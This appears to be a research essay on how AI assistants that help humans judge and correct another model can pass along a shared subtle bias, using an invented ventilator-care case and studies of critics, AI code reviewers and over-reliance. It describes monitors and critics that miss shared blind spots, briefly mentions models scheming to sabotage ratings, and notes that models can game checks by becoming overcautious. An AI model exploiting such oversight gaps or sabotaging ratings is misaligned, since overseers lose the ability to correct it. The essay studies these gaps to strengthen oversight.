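# When AI-assisted human oversight inherits the biases it is meant to correct

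## What it means to correct an AI system with an AI system's help

Training rarely gives large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, exactly the behaviour their developers intended. Developers therefore train a model, have people judge what it produces, use those judgements to train it further, and repeat the process. Correction-based safety is the strategy of accepting that a system's values may start slightly wrong and relying on people to notice and fix the faults through these repeated rounds.

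People who judge an AI system's answers increasingly have help from a second AI system, which may summarise a long answer, list its weaknesses or give its own verdict. This help lets them assess work that would be too hard for them alone. But the second system is also trained, and it may have the same small bias as the system it helps to check. The bias can then pass into the judgements that are meant to remove it.

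Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic writes that training is far from perfect, so a given version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views, and people need to be able to identify and correct these before they spread. It attributes unsafe behaviour partly to values that are "overtly or subtly harmful". The subtly harmful ones are harder to correct because they are harder to notice.

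The model under review is the AI system whose behaviour people judge and correct. The assistant is the AI system that helps them judge, and it may be the same model, a related one or an unrelated one. The overseer is the human whose judgement is meant to correct the model under review. The correction signal is the set of labels, rankings, scores or decisions that developers use in training to change the model.

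### From a judgement to a changed model

Developers usually turn judgements into changed behaviour through preference training, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes it in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on prompts paired with good answers. Then people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and these comparisons train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a single score for how strongly people would prefer it. Finally, developers train the original model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point.

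People can't read every answer that training generates, so the reward model scores answers in their place. It learns whatever pattern their choices had. The standard formula gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^(−(a−b))), where a and b are the two answers' scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A's score is about 0.41 higher, it is 60%.

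Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* that human oversight depends on people judging accurately. When outputs are too long to read closely, too technical to check or too numerous, overseers start to reward whatever looks good. These researchers at Google DeepMind asked raters recruited online to decide whether single sentences from the answers of Gemini, Google's model, were accurate. The raters, who could search the web, got 75.1% of 1,918 sentences right, while an AI fact-checker got 87.7%.

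Combining people with the fact-checker raised accuracy further, to 89.3% when people decided the sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence, and to 91.3% when they also saw the evidence it had found. Using AI to help people judge what they could not judge well alone is called amplified oversight, or scalable oversight in older usage. So the case for an assistant is strong, and refusing all help would make the correction signal worse on many tasks.

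The same experiments also showed over-reliance, meaning that raters followed the assistant where they would have judged better alone. When the assistant showed its verdict with its reasoning or its confidence, raters did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the assistant had got wrong. Jain and colleagues could measure this because every sentence had a reference label, but advice that weighs one good against another usually has no such label.

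### A tilt in end-of-life advice

Suppose a model advises on end-of-life care. In some cases, further treatment may give the patient more time, a switch to comfort care would spare them suffering, and a conscientious doctor could recommend either. Across 100 such cases, the model is meant to recommend longer treatment in 50 and comfort care in 50, but it recommends longer treatment in 60. It has a tilt of 10 percentage points toward longer treatment.

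A tilt is a small, systematic deviation from the intended values that is visible across many of a system's outputs but not in any single one. Suppose a system recommends longer treatment in 60 of 100 cases, which is ten too many. Each of the 60 recommendations is defensible, and an overseer can't tell from the case files which ten are the excess. An overseer who checks only whether each answer is acceptable could therefore approve all 100 without noticing the tilt.

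Counting a model's recommendations can help reveal a bias if the count is large enough. If an unbiased model had an independent 50% chance of recommending longer treatment in each case, it would still do so 60 or more times in about 3% of batches of 100 cases. Chance is no longer a serious explanation when the model recommends longer treatment in 600 of 1,000 cases. But reviewers can recognize a bias from the count only if they know what the split should have been.

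The 50–50 split in the example is an assumption that gives the tilt a definite size. Real medicine offers no such figure. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* that medical ethics deliberately leaves its main values unranked, so reasonable physicians resolve the same conflict differently. They gave 25 US physicians and 12 language models 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same recommendation. When asked about each case ten times, 11 of the 12 models gave the same recommendation every time in at least half of the cases, and the models were no less consistent where physicians disagreed most.

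The models' written explanations reveal little of this. On average they mentioned 86% of the values at stake, counting both sides of each dilemma equally, before settling on one option, so a single answer reads as a fair discussion with a reasonable conclusion. The pattern is visible only across the full set of answers, where four of the models gave patient autonomy a weight between 6.1% and 12.8%, compared with 43.7% for the physicians taken together.

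This is the closest evidence to the example, but it isn't very close. The other eight models were no further from the pooled physicians than most individual physicians were, and the panel was a small convenience sample. The direction of the tilt in the example, towards longer treatment, is invented. Chandak and colleagues did not measure such a tilt, and neither did Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026) in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, where three specialists rated answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model queried in 2024, for bias affecting marginalised groups.

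### Why more judges do not remove a shared lean

Whether asking more people helps depends on the kind of error they make. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman defines bias as the average error in a set of judgements and noise as the variability of the errors. *Noise*, his book with Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates the difference with two teams of five shooters. The biased team's shots cluster below and to the left of the bullseye, while the noisy team's shots land all over the target with their centre near the bullseye.

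Suppose each overseer estimates what share of the balanced end-of-life cases should end in longer treatment, and the intended answer is 50%. Each estimate has a random error of typically 20 points, independent of the others, and all the overseers share a lean of 10 points towards longer treatment. Averaging n estimates divides the random error by √n but leaves the lean unchanged, so the typical total error is √(10² + 20²/n).

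| Overseers | Random error of the average | Shared lean | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 10 points | 22.4 points |
| 100 | 2 points | 10 points | 10.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 10 points | 10.0 points |

Averaging the judgments of a hundred overseers shrinks the random error tenfold, and the average settles close to 60%. That figure looks precise, but it matches what the tilted model does, so comparing the two would reveal nothing to correct. NIST, the American standards institute, defines systematic error as the difference between the true value and the mean of infinitely many measurements, which means that averaging more measurements cannot remove it.

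High agreement among judges is no safeguard either. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that systematic error in labels can lead researchers to wrong conclusions even when accuracy and agreement are high. Measuring a bias in human feedback requires something to compare the feedback with. When the feedback is the only source of reward, there is nothing to compare it with, a difficulty that *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) acknowledges. In the example, somebody would have to know from a source outside the loop that the answer is 50.

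AI judges that replace people also tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Errors that coincide more often than chance would produce are called correlated errors, and they make averaging less effective even at reducing noise. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a panel of ten language models provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges would.

Human overseers who start out independent can lose that independence. In the same interview as Kahneman's definition, Olivier Sibony advises companies to have people judge separately before anyone averages their answers, because once the boss has spoken, the others drift towards the boss's answer. An assistant that shows its verdict to 100 overseers before they decide is in the boss's position. Overseers who had no shared bias before seeing the verdict can then develop one, and the average of their verdicts will reflect it.

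### How a tilt can survive correction

In the end-of-life example, the model being corrected has a tilt of 10 points. Its case analyses are long, and the overseers read them with an AI assistant.

First, the assisting AI may share the bias of the system it is helping to correct. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* compared three language models with a panel of physicians on 44 cases, using κ, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement. The models agreed substantially with one another (0.73), as did the physicians (0.77), but agreement between individual models and the physicians' consensus ranged from 0 to 0.32. A second model can therefore agree with the first where both depart from what physicians think, and an overseer could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation. The figures don't show whether the models lean in a common direction.

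A human overseer may adopt the bias of the AI system that assists them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Green and Chen (2019) gave people pretrial case files with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them, because participants anchored on the number. How far people follow the AI seems to vary from person to person. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators with a favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected, while those with a less favourable view corrected more but also overcorrected more.

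Training may then preserve the biases that overseers adopted from the AI system. If their comparisons favour longer treatment 60% of the time, the reward model fits them best by scoring longer treatment about 0.41 higher, and it cannot distinguish a bias from a considered preference. The next version of the model is trained against those scores. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that this stage can amplify a bias that the reward model has absorbed. They focus on raters who work under stress and offer a hypothesis with no measurements of their own, but the process they describe would apply to a bias from any source.

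None of these steps is inevitable. In the medical ethics study, the researchers adjusted the three models towards the physicians' consensus, and the models' agreement with it was then between κ = 0.73 and 0.82. Correction worked in that case, but it is doubtful when an AI assistant has helped shape the target.

The problem can arise without any deception by the AI. The end-of-life model and the assistant used to review it each give the kind of advice that their training made likely. The model isn't hiding its tilt, and the assistant isn't skewing its verdicts to protect a related model, so even a perfect test for deception would find nothing wrong with either. Jain and colleagues do worry that future systems might scheme and sabotage the rating process, but they list that as a separate reason to keep people involved.

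One round of correction may reduce the tilt, but developers run many rounds, and repeated correction could reach the intended values, stop short of them, or strengthen the tilt. In the example, the first outcome means that the 10-point tilt shrinks towards zero and the advice approaches 50–50. In the second, the tilt levels off above zero, perhaps at 4 points, or perhaps at the full 10 if the overseers never see anything to fix. In the third, it grows past 10 points, and the model recommends longer treatment more often than it did before anyone corrected it.

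Early progress does not show whether correction will eliminate a bias or leave some of it in place. A bias that falls from 10 to 5 to 2.5 over successive rounds is on course for zero, while one that falls from 10 to 7 to 5.5 may be approaching 4. After the first round, both developers could truthfully report an improvement. The final level depends largely on how much of the bias the assistant shares and how much weight its view has in the overseer's verdict.

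## How summaries, critiques and verdicts let a tilt in

An AI assistant can summarize the material an overseer has to review, critique it, or give a verdict on it. Bias enters differently in each case, and an example with one invented patient can illustrate all three.

An 81-year-old man with severe lung disease has spent nine days on a ventilator. The model under review writes a six-page analysis recommending ten more days of ventilation. Its second answer to the same prompt sets out the same facts but recommends comfort care. Three of the facts favour continuing: his kidneys have recovered, about one in three such patients leaves hospital alive, and his daughter wants more time. Three favour comfort care: most survivors need nursing care for life, he once told his family he would hate to live that way, and he is in distress whenever nurses lighten his sedation. A conscientious doctor could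 choose either answer. The overseer has to mark one as better, with help from an assistant that shares the model's tilt towards longer treatment.

### What a summary leaves out

Suppose an assistant summarizes six pages about a patient in one paragraph for the overseer: "The patient's kidneys have recovered, and about a third of similar patients leave hospital alive. His daughter wants more time. Many survivors need long-term care." All of this is true, but the summary omits the patient's own wish and his distress, and it weakens "most survivors" to "many". An overseer who reads only the summary can't know what to ask about.

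Every summary leaves something out, so one omission is weak evidence of a tilt. Suppose the assistant drops two of the six facts in each of 100 such cases. An even-handed assistant would drop about 100 facts from each side. A tilted one might drop 120 that favour comfort care and 80 that favour treatment, but a reviewer would have to go back through all 100 analyses and count the omissions to find this out.

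Software can't yet do that counting reliably. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) explains that omissions are hard to detect because, unlike false statements, they leave no text to inspect. Its method intervenes on a chosen fact in the source text and measures how much the summary depends on it. The researchers tested it on 80 matched pairs of summaries, with one summary in each pair covering the fact and the other omitting it. After they adjusted for harmless rewording, the method scored between 0.591 and 0.624 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

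The best evidence that summaries lean in a consistent direction comes from science and medicine. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. It looked for three ways of widening a finding: dropping a quantity ("patients benefit" for "40% of patients benefited"), changing a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. So did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of those abstracts, and 80 when the prompt included an instruction to avoid inaccuracies.

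Compression alone doesn't explain the models' lean toward broad conclusions. For full clinical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had expert summaries written for a medical digest, and these were not reliably broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', though a broad conclusion isn't always unwarranted. Summaries from the three Claude models in the study didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts either, so a language model can avoid this lean. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newer models in March 2025.

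Overgeneralising matters for the man on the ventilator because clinical trials often test whether a treatment works. If a summary turns "this treatment helped some patients in this trial" into "this treatment helps", it will probably strengthen the case for treating, even if nobody prefers longer treatment.

However, a model can distort many texts without tilting them in one direction overall. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that summaries changed the sentiment of the original in about a fifth of cases. GPT-3.5-turbo changed the sentiment of 16.0% of product reviews, but the changes nearly cancelled out, since adding up the separate shifts gives 7.9% that became more positive and 8.1% that became more negative. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, made 23.8% of the reviews more negative and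 only 10.7% more positive, a net shift of 13 points toward the negative.

Even the net figure should be read with care, because Alessa and colleagues sorted texts into positive, neutral and negative, and a text already in the positive category can only move down. If most of the reviews were positive, random errors would produce a net shift towards negative even without a tilt. The models are also old. The study is therefore more useful for its method, which compares the output with the original and records the direction of each change, than for its estimate of how large a tilt is today.

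Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, measured framing, which is subtler than sentiment. They counted a summary as framed if it presents events through an interpretive lens, for example by stressing one aspect or assigning blame. In one of their examples, a human editor wrote that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages, while a model wrote that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal". Across 27 systems summarising BBC articles, many of the larger models framed health and science stories more often than the human editors, who did so in 31% of cases. Pastorino and Moosavi recorded whether a frame was present but not which way it pointed, so their figures show how much opportunity there is for a tilt, but not whether the summaries had one.

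Two other studies bear more directly on what the invented summary left out. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), psychologists read model-written summaries of people's life stories and found that the models made events sound more positive than they had been for the person and gave too little emphasis to emotionally weighty events. The patient's distress is that kind of event. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models summarized 300 public opinions at a time. Every model represented minority opinions less well than the rest on every topic, and the gap was about 34 times the gap between randomly chosen groups. A summary might also underrepresent a patient's unusual wishes, although neither study looked at medical decisions.

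Developers also drop information on purpose. *Hodoscope* (2026) is a tool for monitoring AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. A language model reduces each step to two lines of about ten words, one on what the agent did and one on its likely motive. The prompt tells the model to leave out the content of successful results, so that similar actions in different projects get nearly identical descriptions. This makes unusual behaviour easier to spot across a large collection. But the line about motive is a guess, and if the guesses are usually generous, the agent's actions will look well meant to the overseer.

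The same choices arise when developers use AI to audit AI. In automated red teaming, agents search for situations in which a model behaves badly and then report what they found. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that this takes a lot of judgement about which behaviours to look for, how to build the test, how to interpret what happened and how to present it. They cite 2025 work by Anthropic's Alignment Science team as an example of agents generating test environments. An audit agent with a tilt towards longer treatment may never build a test for that tilt, and its report would then miss the tilt while being accurate about every test it ran.

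Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they are least likely to catch. They haven't measured this effect, but their argument for it doesn't depend on any agent trying to deceive.

Showing the overseer more of the original is a limited remedy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who saw an agent's full list of steps with summaries in between still missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

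### Which flaws a critic raises

In this field, a critic is a model that reads a question and an answer and lists the answer's problems. A critique is safer than a summary in one respect, because the overseer can still read the whole answer. The risk is that the critic leaves some problems off the list.

Suppose the assistant criticizes the comfort-care answer for giving no source for its claim about nursing care, mentioning the daughter's view only once, and not considering a shorter trial of ventilation. It criticizes the longer-treatment answer for giving a survival figure without an age range and for not naming anyone to review the case after ten days. All five comments are correct, so an overseer who checks each one will find the assistant a reliable critic. But none mentions that the longer-treatment answer gives the patient's own wish a single line on page five.

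*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, an influential early critic, to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. First, paid programmers inserted a subtle bug into ChatGPT's code and wrote an explanation of it as if they had caught it in review. To keep the bugs difficult, they also checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

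The programmers then ranked several critiques of the sabotaged code, fairly consistently, because they knew what a good critique had to find. Those rankings were used to train a reward model, which was used to train the critic. Finally, a search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose among them by the reward model's score plus a bonus for each passage commented on. A larger bonus produced longer critiques, which caught more bugs but also contained more false or trivial complaints.

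CriticGPT worked well. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more inserted bugs than programmers who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each task. McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a human had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person rechecked the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. The figure was 6% when a second person rechecked flawless-rated answers without a critique. Critics can therefore correct errors that human raters have already put into the correction signal.

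The way the programmers used the critic's help raises more concern about a tilt. They started from a critique the model had already written, and they kept or deleted its comments more often than they added new ones. This protects well against false comments but poorly against missing ones.

McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new ones, and that new consistent biases in the labels could make the trained model worse. They didn't test this because training full models with and without the critic's help would have been too expensive.

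The training method is also hard to apply to questions of value. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse, probably because raters agreed less about which critique was best. In the ventilator case, nobody can insert a bug by changing "comfort care" to "longer treatment", because both are defensible. A narrower method would work, in which clinicians delete the patient's wish from some analyses and the daughter's from others, then check whether the critic flags both omissions equally often.

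Since 2024, critic models have mostly worked on problems with checkable answers. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses such answers to help filter critiques. A weaker model criticises a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model revises it. The critique is kept for training only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a check for relevance and usefulness. End-of-life advice has no answer key, so only the second check is available, and deciding whether a comment about suffering is "useful" requires the same judgement that may be tilted.

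A critic can reach the right verdict and still be untrustworthy. *RefCritic* (2025) reports that critics often reached correct judgements through superficial reasoning, and that their feedback then did little to improve the answers. *Critique-RL* (2025) addresses a similar weakness by training critics first to detect errors and then to suggest useful changes.

Even critics tied to hard evidence handle some errors better than others. *ExecuCritic* (2026) describes a code critic whose training depends on running the code. The critic reduced every type of error, but the largest relative gains came on faulty imports (34%), crashes while running (28%) and type or numerical errors (28%), which were also the errors it flagged most reliably. This unevenness is fairly harmless in code, because people will notice a program that still fails its tests, but there is no such test to catch advice that underweights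 suffering.

A checklist can lead a critic to check for problems it would otherwise overlook. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), the critic checks for 12 categories of error that the researchers set in advance, and must give evidence for each error it reports. A medical checklist could include "gives the patient's own wishes enough weight", which would have caught the gap in the invented critique. But someone has to think of that category, and the critic still has to judge how much weight is enough. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025), some critics kept their mistaken view even when the researchers had given them the correct answer.

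### Code review at OpenAI

By late 2025, OpenAI had moved from a research critic to one in daily use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI reviewer examines every code change proposed inside the company. Outside the company, it handled more than 100,000 proposed changes a day as of October 2025. Unlike CriticGPT, it can search the whole codebase and run programs.

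The designers deliberately made it less talkative. People stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so Trębacz and colleagues accepted that it would miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer bad comments. They express the value of a comment as

P(correct) × benefit − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct comment adds 60 points, checking any comment subtracts 5, and a false alarm subtracts another 10. The reviewer should then comment only if it is more than about 21% sure the comment is correct. If a correct comment adds only 20 points, that threshold rises to 50%.

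This gives a simple account of how a critic of medical advice could leave out one kind of flaw without ever being wrong. Suppose it assigns 60 points to a correct comment about lost survival time and 20 to one about needless suffering. It will mention lost survival time on a suspicion, but needless suffering only when it is fairly certain. Developers reviewing code have some idea of how much harm a bug does, but in the ventilator case, the relative worth of the two comments is the very question the doctors are trying to answer.

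The prompt in OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* tells the reviewing model to focus on issues that affect correctness, performance, security and maintainability, among other things. Trębacz and colleagues also let developers write their own instructions to adjust the balance between missed bugs and false alarms. People can at least inspect written priorities, unlike those a model has absorbed in training.

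The reviewer and the code-writing system are the same underlying model, given different tasks. Trębacz and colleagues recognize that this could weaken the check. They found that code authors made changes after 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by the model, compared with 53% for code written by people. As the reviewer's computing budget shrank, its ability to find known bugs also fell faster on the model's code. Shared blind spots could explain both gaps, but so could differences in the kind of work that people and the model do. The team concludes that oversight has not weakened meaningfully so far, but admits that it has no clean way to measure this. All of its evidence is about bugs, and a tilt in values would be even harder to detect.

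### Where a verdict draws the line

A verdict is the shortest form of help. The assistant reads both answers about the man on the ventilator and gives longer treatment 8 out of 10 and comfort care 7. Both scores are reasonable, and a doctor might have given the same ones. The overseer learns which answer scored higher, but not how much weight the assistant gave the patient's wish.

Two different properties determine how good such a judge is. One is sensitivity, its ability to tell flawed work from sound work. The other is its criterion, the point at which it objects. A nervous smoke alarm and a relaxed one can be equally good at distinguishing smoke from steam, but the nervous one goes off more often for both. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. If H is the share of flawed answers that the judge rejects and F is the share of sound answers that it rejects, then

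d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A more negative c means that the judge objects more readily.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used this to test five language models as overseers. In each of 19 tasks, an AI assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all of a customer's requirements or failed to meet exactly one. The overseer saw real customer reviews, including the one that exposed the problem, and had to accept or reject the recommendation.

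Chen and colleagues varied the procedural trace, the assistant's account of the steps it had supposedly taken. Every overseer judged each task with no trace, with a trace of four short steps, and with a detailed walk through each requirement. The most elaborate version added a claim to have double-checked the critical requirement, which was false whenever the recommendation was flawed. Recommendation and evidence stayed the same throughout. The common worry is that a confident account of careful checking will lull an overseer into accepting bad work. The opposite happened:

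| Trace shown | Flawed work rejected | Sound work rejected | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 | 80% |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 | 75% |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 | 70% |
| Detailed, with claim of double-checking | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 | 70% |

The overseers had become more suspicious, but no worse at spotting flaws. They were already catching almost every flawed recommendation, so the additional ones they rejected were sound. Someone who looked only at accuracy would see a fall from 80% to 70% and might look for a more capable model, which would not fix the problem.

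The effect varied widely between models. Qwen3-next-80b, an open-weight model from Alibaba, went from rejecting 58% of sound recommendations to rejecting 96%. Two Claude Opus models moved much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. The false rejections were partly due to the reviews not showing which restaurant they described, which about 60% of them cited. Adding the restaurant's name removed that complaint and cut false rejections sharply, but Qwen's rate still rose from 25% to 65% as the trace grew. Its average stated confidence was nearly the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9).

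The study covered only restaurant choices, always kept the decisive evidence in view, and included no human overseers. A trace might still hide a less visible error. But the result shows that irrelevant packaging can shift a judge's criterion without reducing its ability to detect flaws.

For a tilt to follow, the criterion has to differ between the two kinds of recommendation. Chen and colleagues didn't look for that, but it is easy to construct. Suppose some end-of-life analyses contain real flaws, such as a misread test result, and the assistant distinguishes flawed from sound analyses equally well whichever option they recommend (d′ = 2). It simply objects more readily to comfort care:

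| Recommendation | Flawed analyses rejected | Sound analyses rejected | Accuracy if half are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer treatment | 69% | 7% | 81% |
| Comfort care | 93% | 31% | 81% |

Accuracy is the same in both rows, so a developer who tested the assistant separately on each kind of recommendation would find no problem. But if the assistant reviews 100 sound analyses from the tilted model, 60 for longer treatment and 40 for comfort care, it approves about 56 of the first group and 28 of the second. Two thirds of the approved analyses are then for longer treatment, so filtering has increased the model's tilt from 10 points to about 17. Comparing how often the assistant rejects sound work on each side would reveal the problem, but only if someone else has decided which work is sound.

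Once a verdict is in a database, it can look like a measurement. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) describe software in which one model prompts another for a risk assessment and the program files the reply as an observation, like a sensor reading. They argue that the opinion gains authority without any new evidence, and that using a better model doesn't fix this. They propose labelling each input by its source, which is sensible because the overseer can then see whose opinion a score of 8 out of 10 is. But their claim that AI judging is structurally unsound goes too far. The fact-checker in the experiments by Jain and colleagues was right more often than the human raters, so a model's verdict can provide real information about an answer.

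In some training methods, no overseer sees the individual verdicts. The best-known example is Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. In its first stage, a model answers a prompt, criticises its own answer against a written principle and revises it, and the developers fine-tune the model on the revisions. In the second stage, a model reads two answers together with a principle and picks the one that fits it better. These picks replace human labels for harmlessness in training the reward model. People write the principles, but a principle such as "choose the more compassionate answer" would still leave the model to decide, in every comparison, whether compassion favours more time or less suffering for the man on the ventilator.

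OpenAI also uses automated checks when it trains models to write code. According to Trębacz and colleagues, these checks should catch as many potential mistakes as possible, even if that makes them over-sensitive. In signal detection terms, OpenAI sets a lower threshold for flagging mistakes in training than in its public reviewer. The team warns that a model may learn to satisfy such a check by becoming overly cautious. If a check flagged one kind of medical advice more readily than others, the model could likewise learn to avoid that advice, even though no person had rejected it.

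Pressure to hand more of this work to AI is growing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produces more code. Reviewers who are short of time have more reason to accept the summary, critique or score they are given.

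## How much of the assistant's tilt people take over

A tilted summary, critique or score affects the correction signal only if the overseer follows it. Reliance, written λ, is the weight the overseer gives the assistant's view in reaching a verdict. It is 0 when the overseer ignores the assistant and 1 when the overseer adopts its view.

Suppose unaided overseers would favour longer treatment in 50% of the balanced end-of-life cases, while the assistant favours it in 60%. If h is the overseers' own rate, a is the assistant's and v is the rate in their assisted verdicts, then

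v = (1 − λ)h + λa, which gives λ = (v − h) / (a − h).

If assisted overseers favour longer treatment in 53% of cases, they have moved 3 of the 10 points towards the assistant, so λ is 0.3. If λ were 0.7, they would have moved 7 points.

Measuring λ requires verdicts on the same cases with and without the assistant's help. The most informative cases are those where the assistant is wrong, because moving towards its answer then makes the verdict worse, whatever the reason for the move. When the assistant is right, an overseer who agrees with it may have deferred to it or may have used its evidence to work out the answer. Overseers can also make the opposite error, which researchers call under-reliance, by keeping a wrong answer when the assistant has the right one.

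### What the rater sees of an AI fact-check

In the Google DeepMind experiments, Jain and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They ran their fact-checker 50 times on each of the 1,918 sentences and defined its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority verdict. Confidence was 62% or less on 280 sentences. These sentences are a good place to look for over-reliance because the fact-checker was right on only 60.5% of them, which was worse than the human raters.

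Ten separate groups, averaging about 72 raters each, worked under different conditions. One group had no help. Eight saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, which consisted of search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and a confidence score. The tenth saw a small debate, with one output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. Three of the conditions show the main result on the 280 sentences:

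| What raters saw | Correct where the AI was right | Correct where the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's own accuracy.)

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were about 15 points more accurate where the AI was right and about 16 points less accurate where it was wrong. On the sentences the AI got wrong, their error rate rose from 38.5% to about 55%, compared with 100% for the AI, so λ was about 0.27. Raters who saw only search results and quotations gained less accuracy where the AI was right but lost none where it was wrong. This was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Jain and colleagues suggest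 that a quotation can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

When the AI was wrong, its verdicts did significant harm only when they came with reasoning or a confidence score, even though every score on these sentences was low. Details that should have helped raters question the verdict seem to have made it more persuasive. The debate and the search results without quotations made little difference, perhaps because raters ignored them.

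Raters over-relied on the AI even though every display included a reminder that the information could mislead them. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Unaided raters then did better on the sentences the AI had got wrong (67.1% instead of 61.4%), but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

The best display also stopped helping as raters gained practice. In a later round, unaided raters got 74.1% of the 280 sentences right, and raters who saw search results with quotations did not do significantly better. Those who saw the full output with its confidence score got only 70.0% right. Raters who can already find the right answer benefit less from an assistant, and following it is more likely to make their answers worse. So a form of help that tests well with new overseers may still harm the judgements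 of experienced ones.

### Labels for questions with several good answers

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied a task that, unlike checking whether a sentence is true, can have several reasonable answers. They recruited 410 people, who made more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, annotators read 200 excerpts from New Yorkers' conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination and marked which of 20 themes each one contained. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

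Some annotators worked alone, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 as a plain list, as a list labelled as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted on the form. Those who worked alone chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested. Those who saw the suggestions chose between 81% and 87%, even when the list was labelled as coming from AI.

This changed which motives for vaccination seemed common among the speakers. When annotators worked alone, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive, with 4 occurrences. Among annotators who saw GPT-4's list, it occurred 19 times and tied for second place. A health department using the labels made with GPT-4's list could draw a different conclusion about why people get vaccinated.

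Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the shift. Annotators who saw suggestions failed simple comprehension checks about as often as those who didn't, and they worked no faster. They also reported more confidence in their answers, so asking overseers how sure they feel would not reveal the influence.

This experiment comes closest to judgements of value of all the experiments on reliance. An annotator who accepts "basing decisions on data" because a speaker mentions infection figures has not made a clear mistake. The excess, like a tilt, shows up only when someone counts the labels across many excerpts. The comparison is limited because the annotators were paid to find themes in strangers' conversations and probably had little stake in the answers. A physician may hold firmer views about suffering, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that experts might resist suggestions better.

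Majority voting can magnify a modest shift in individual choices. Suppose each of five annotators independently has a 45% chance of choosing a theme. At least three will choose it about 41% of the time. If the assistant's suggestion raises each annotator's chance to 70%, a majority will choose it about 84% of the time. The probability of a majority rises by 43 points, although each annotator's probability rises by only 25. Real annotators are not this uniform, but the example shows why λ can be higher for a panel's decision than for its members.

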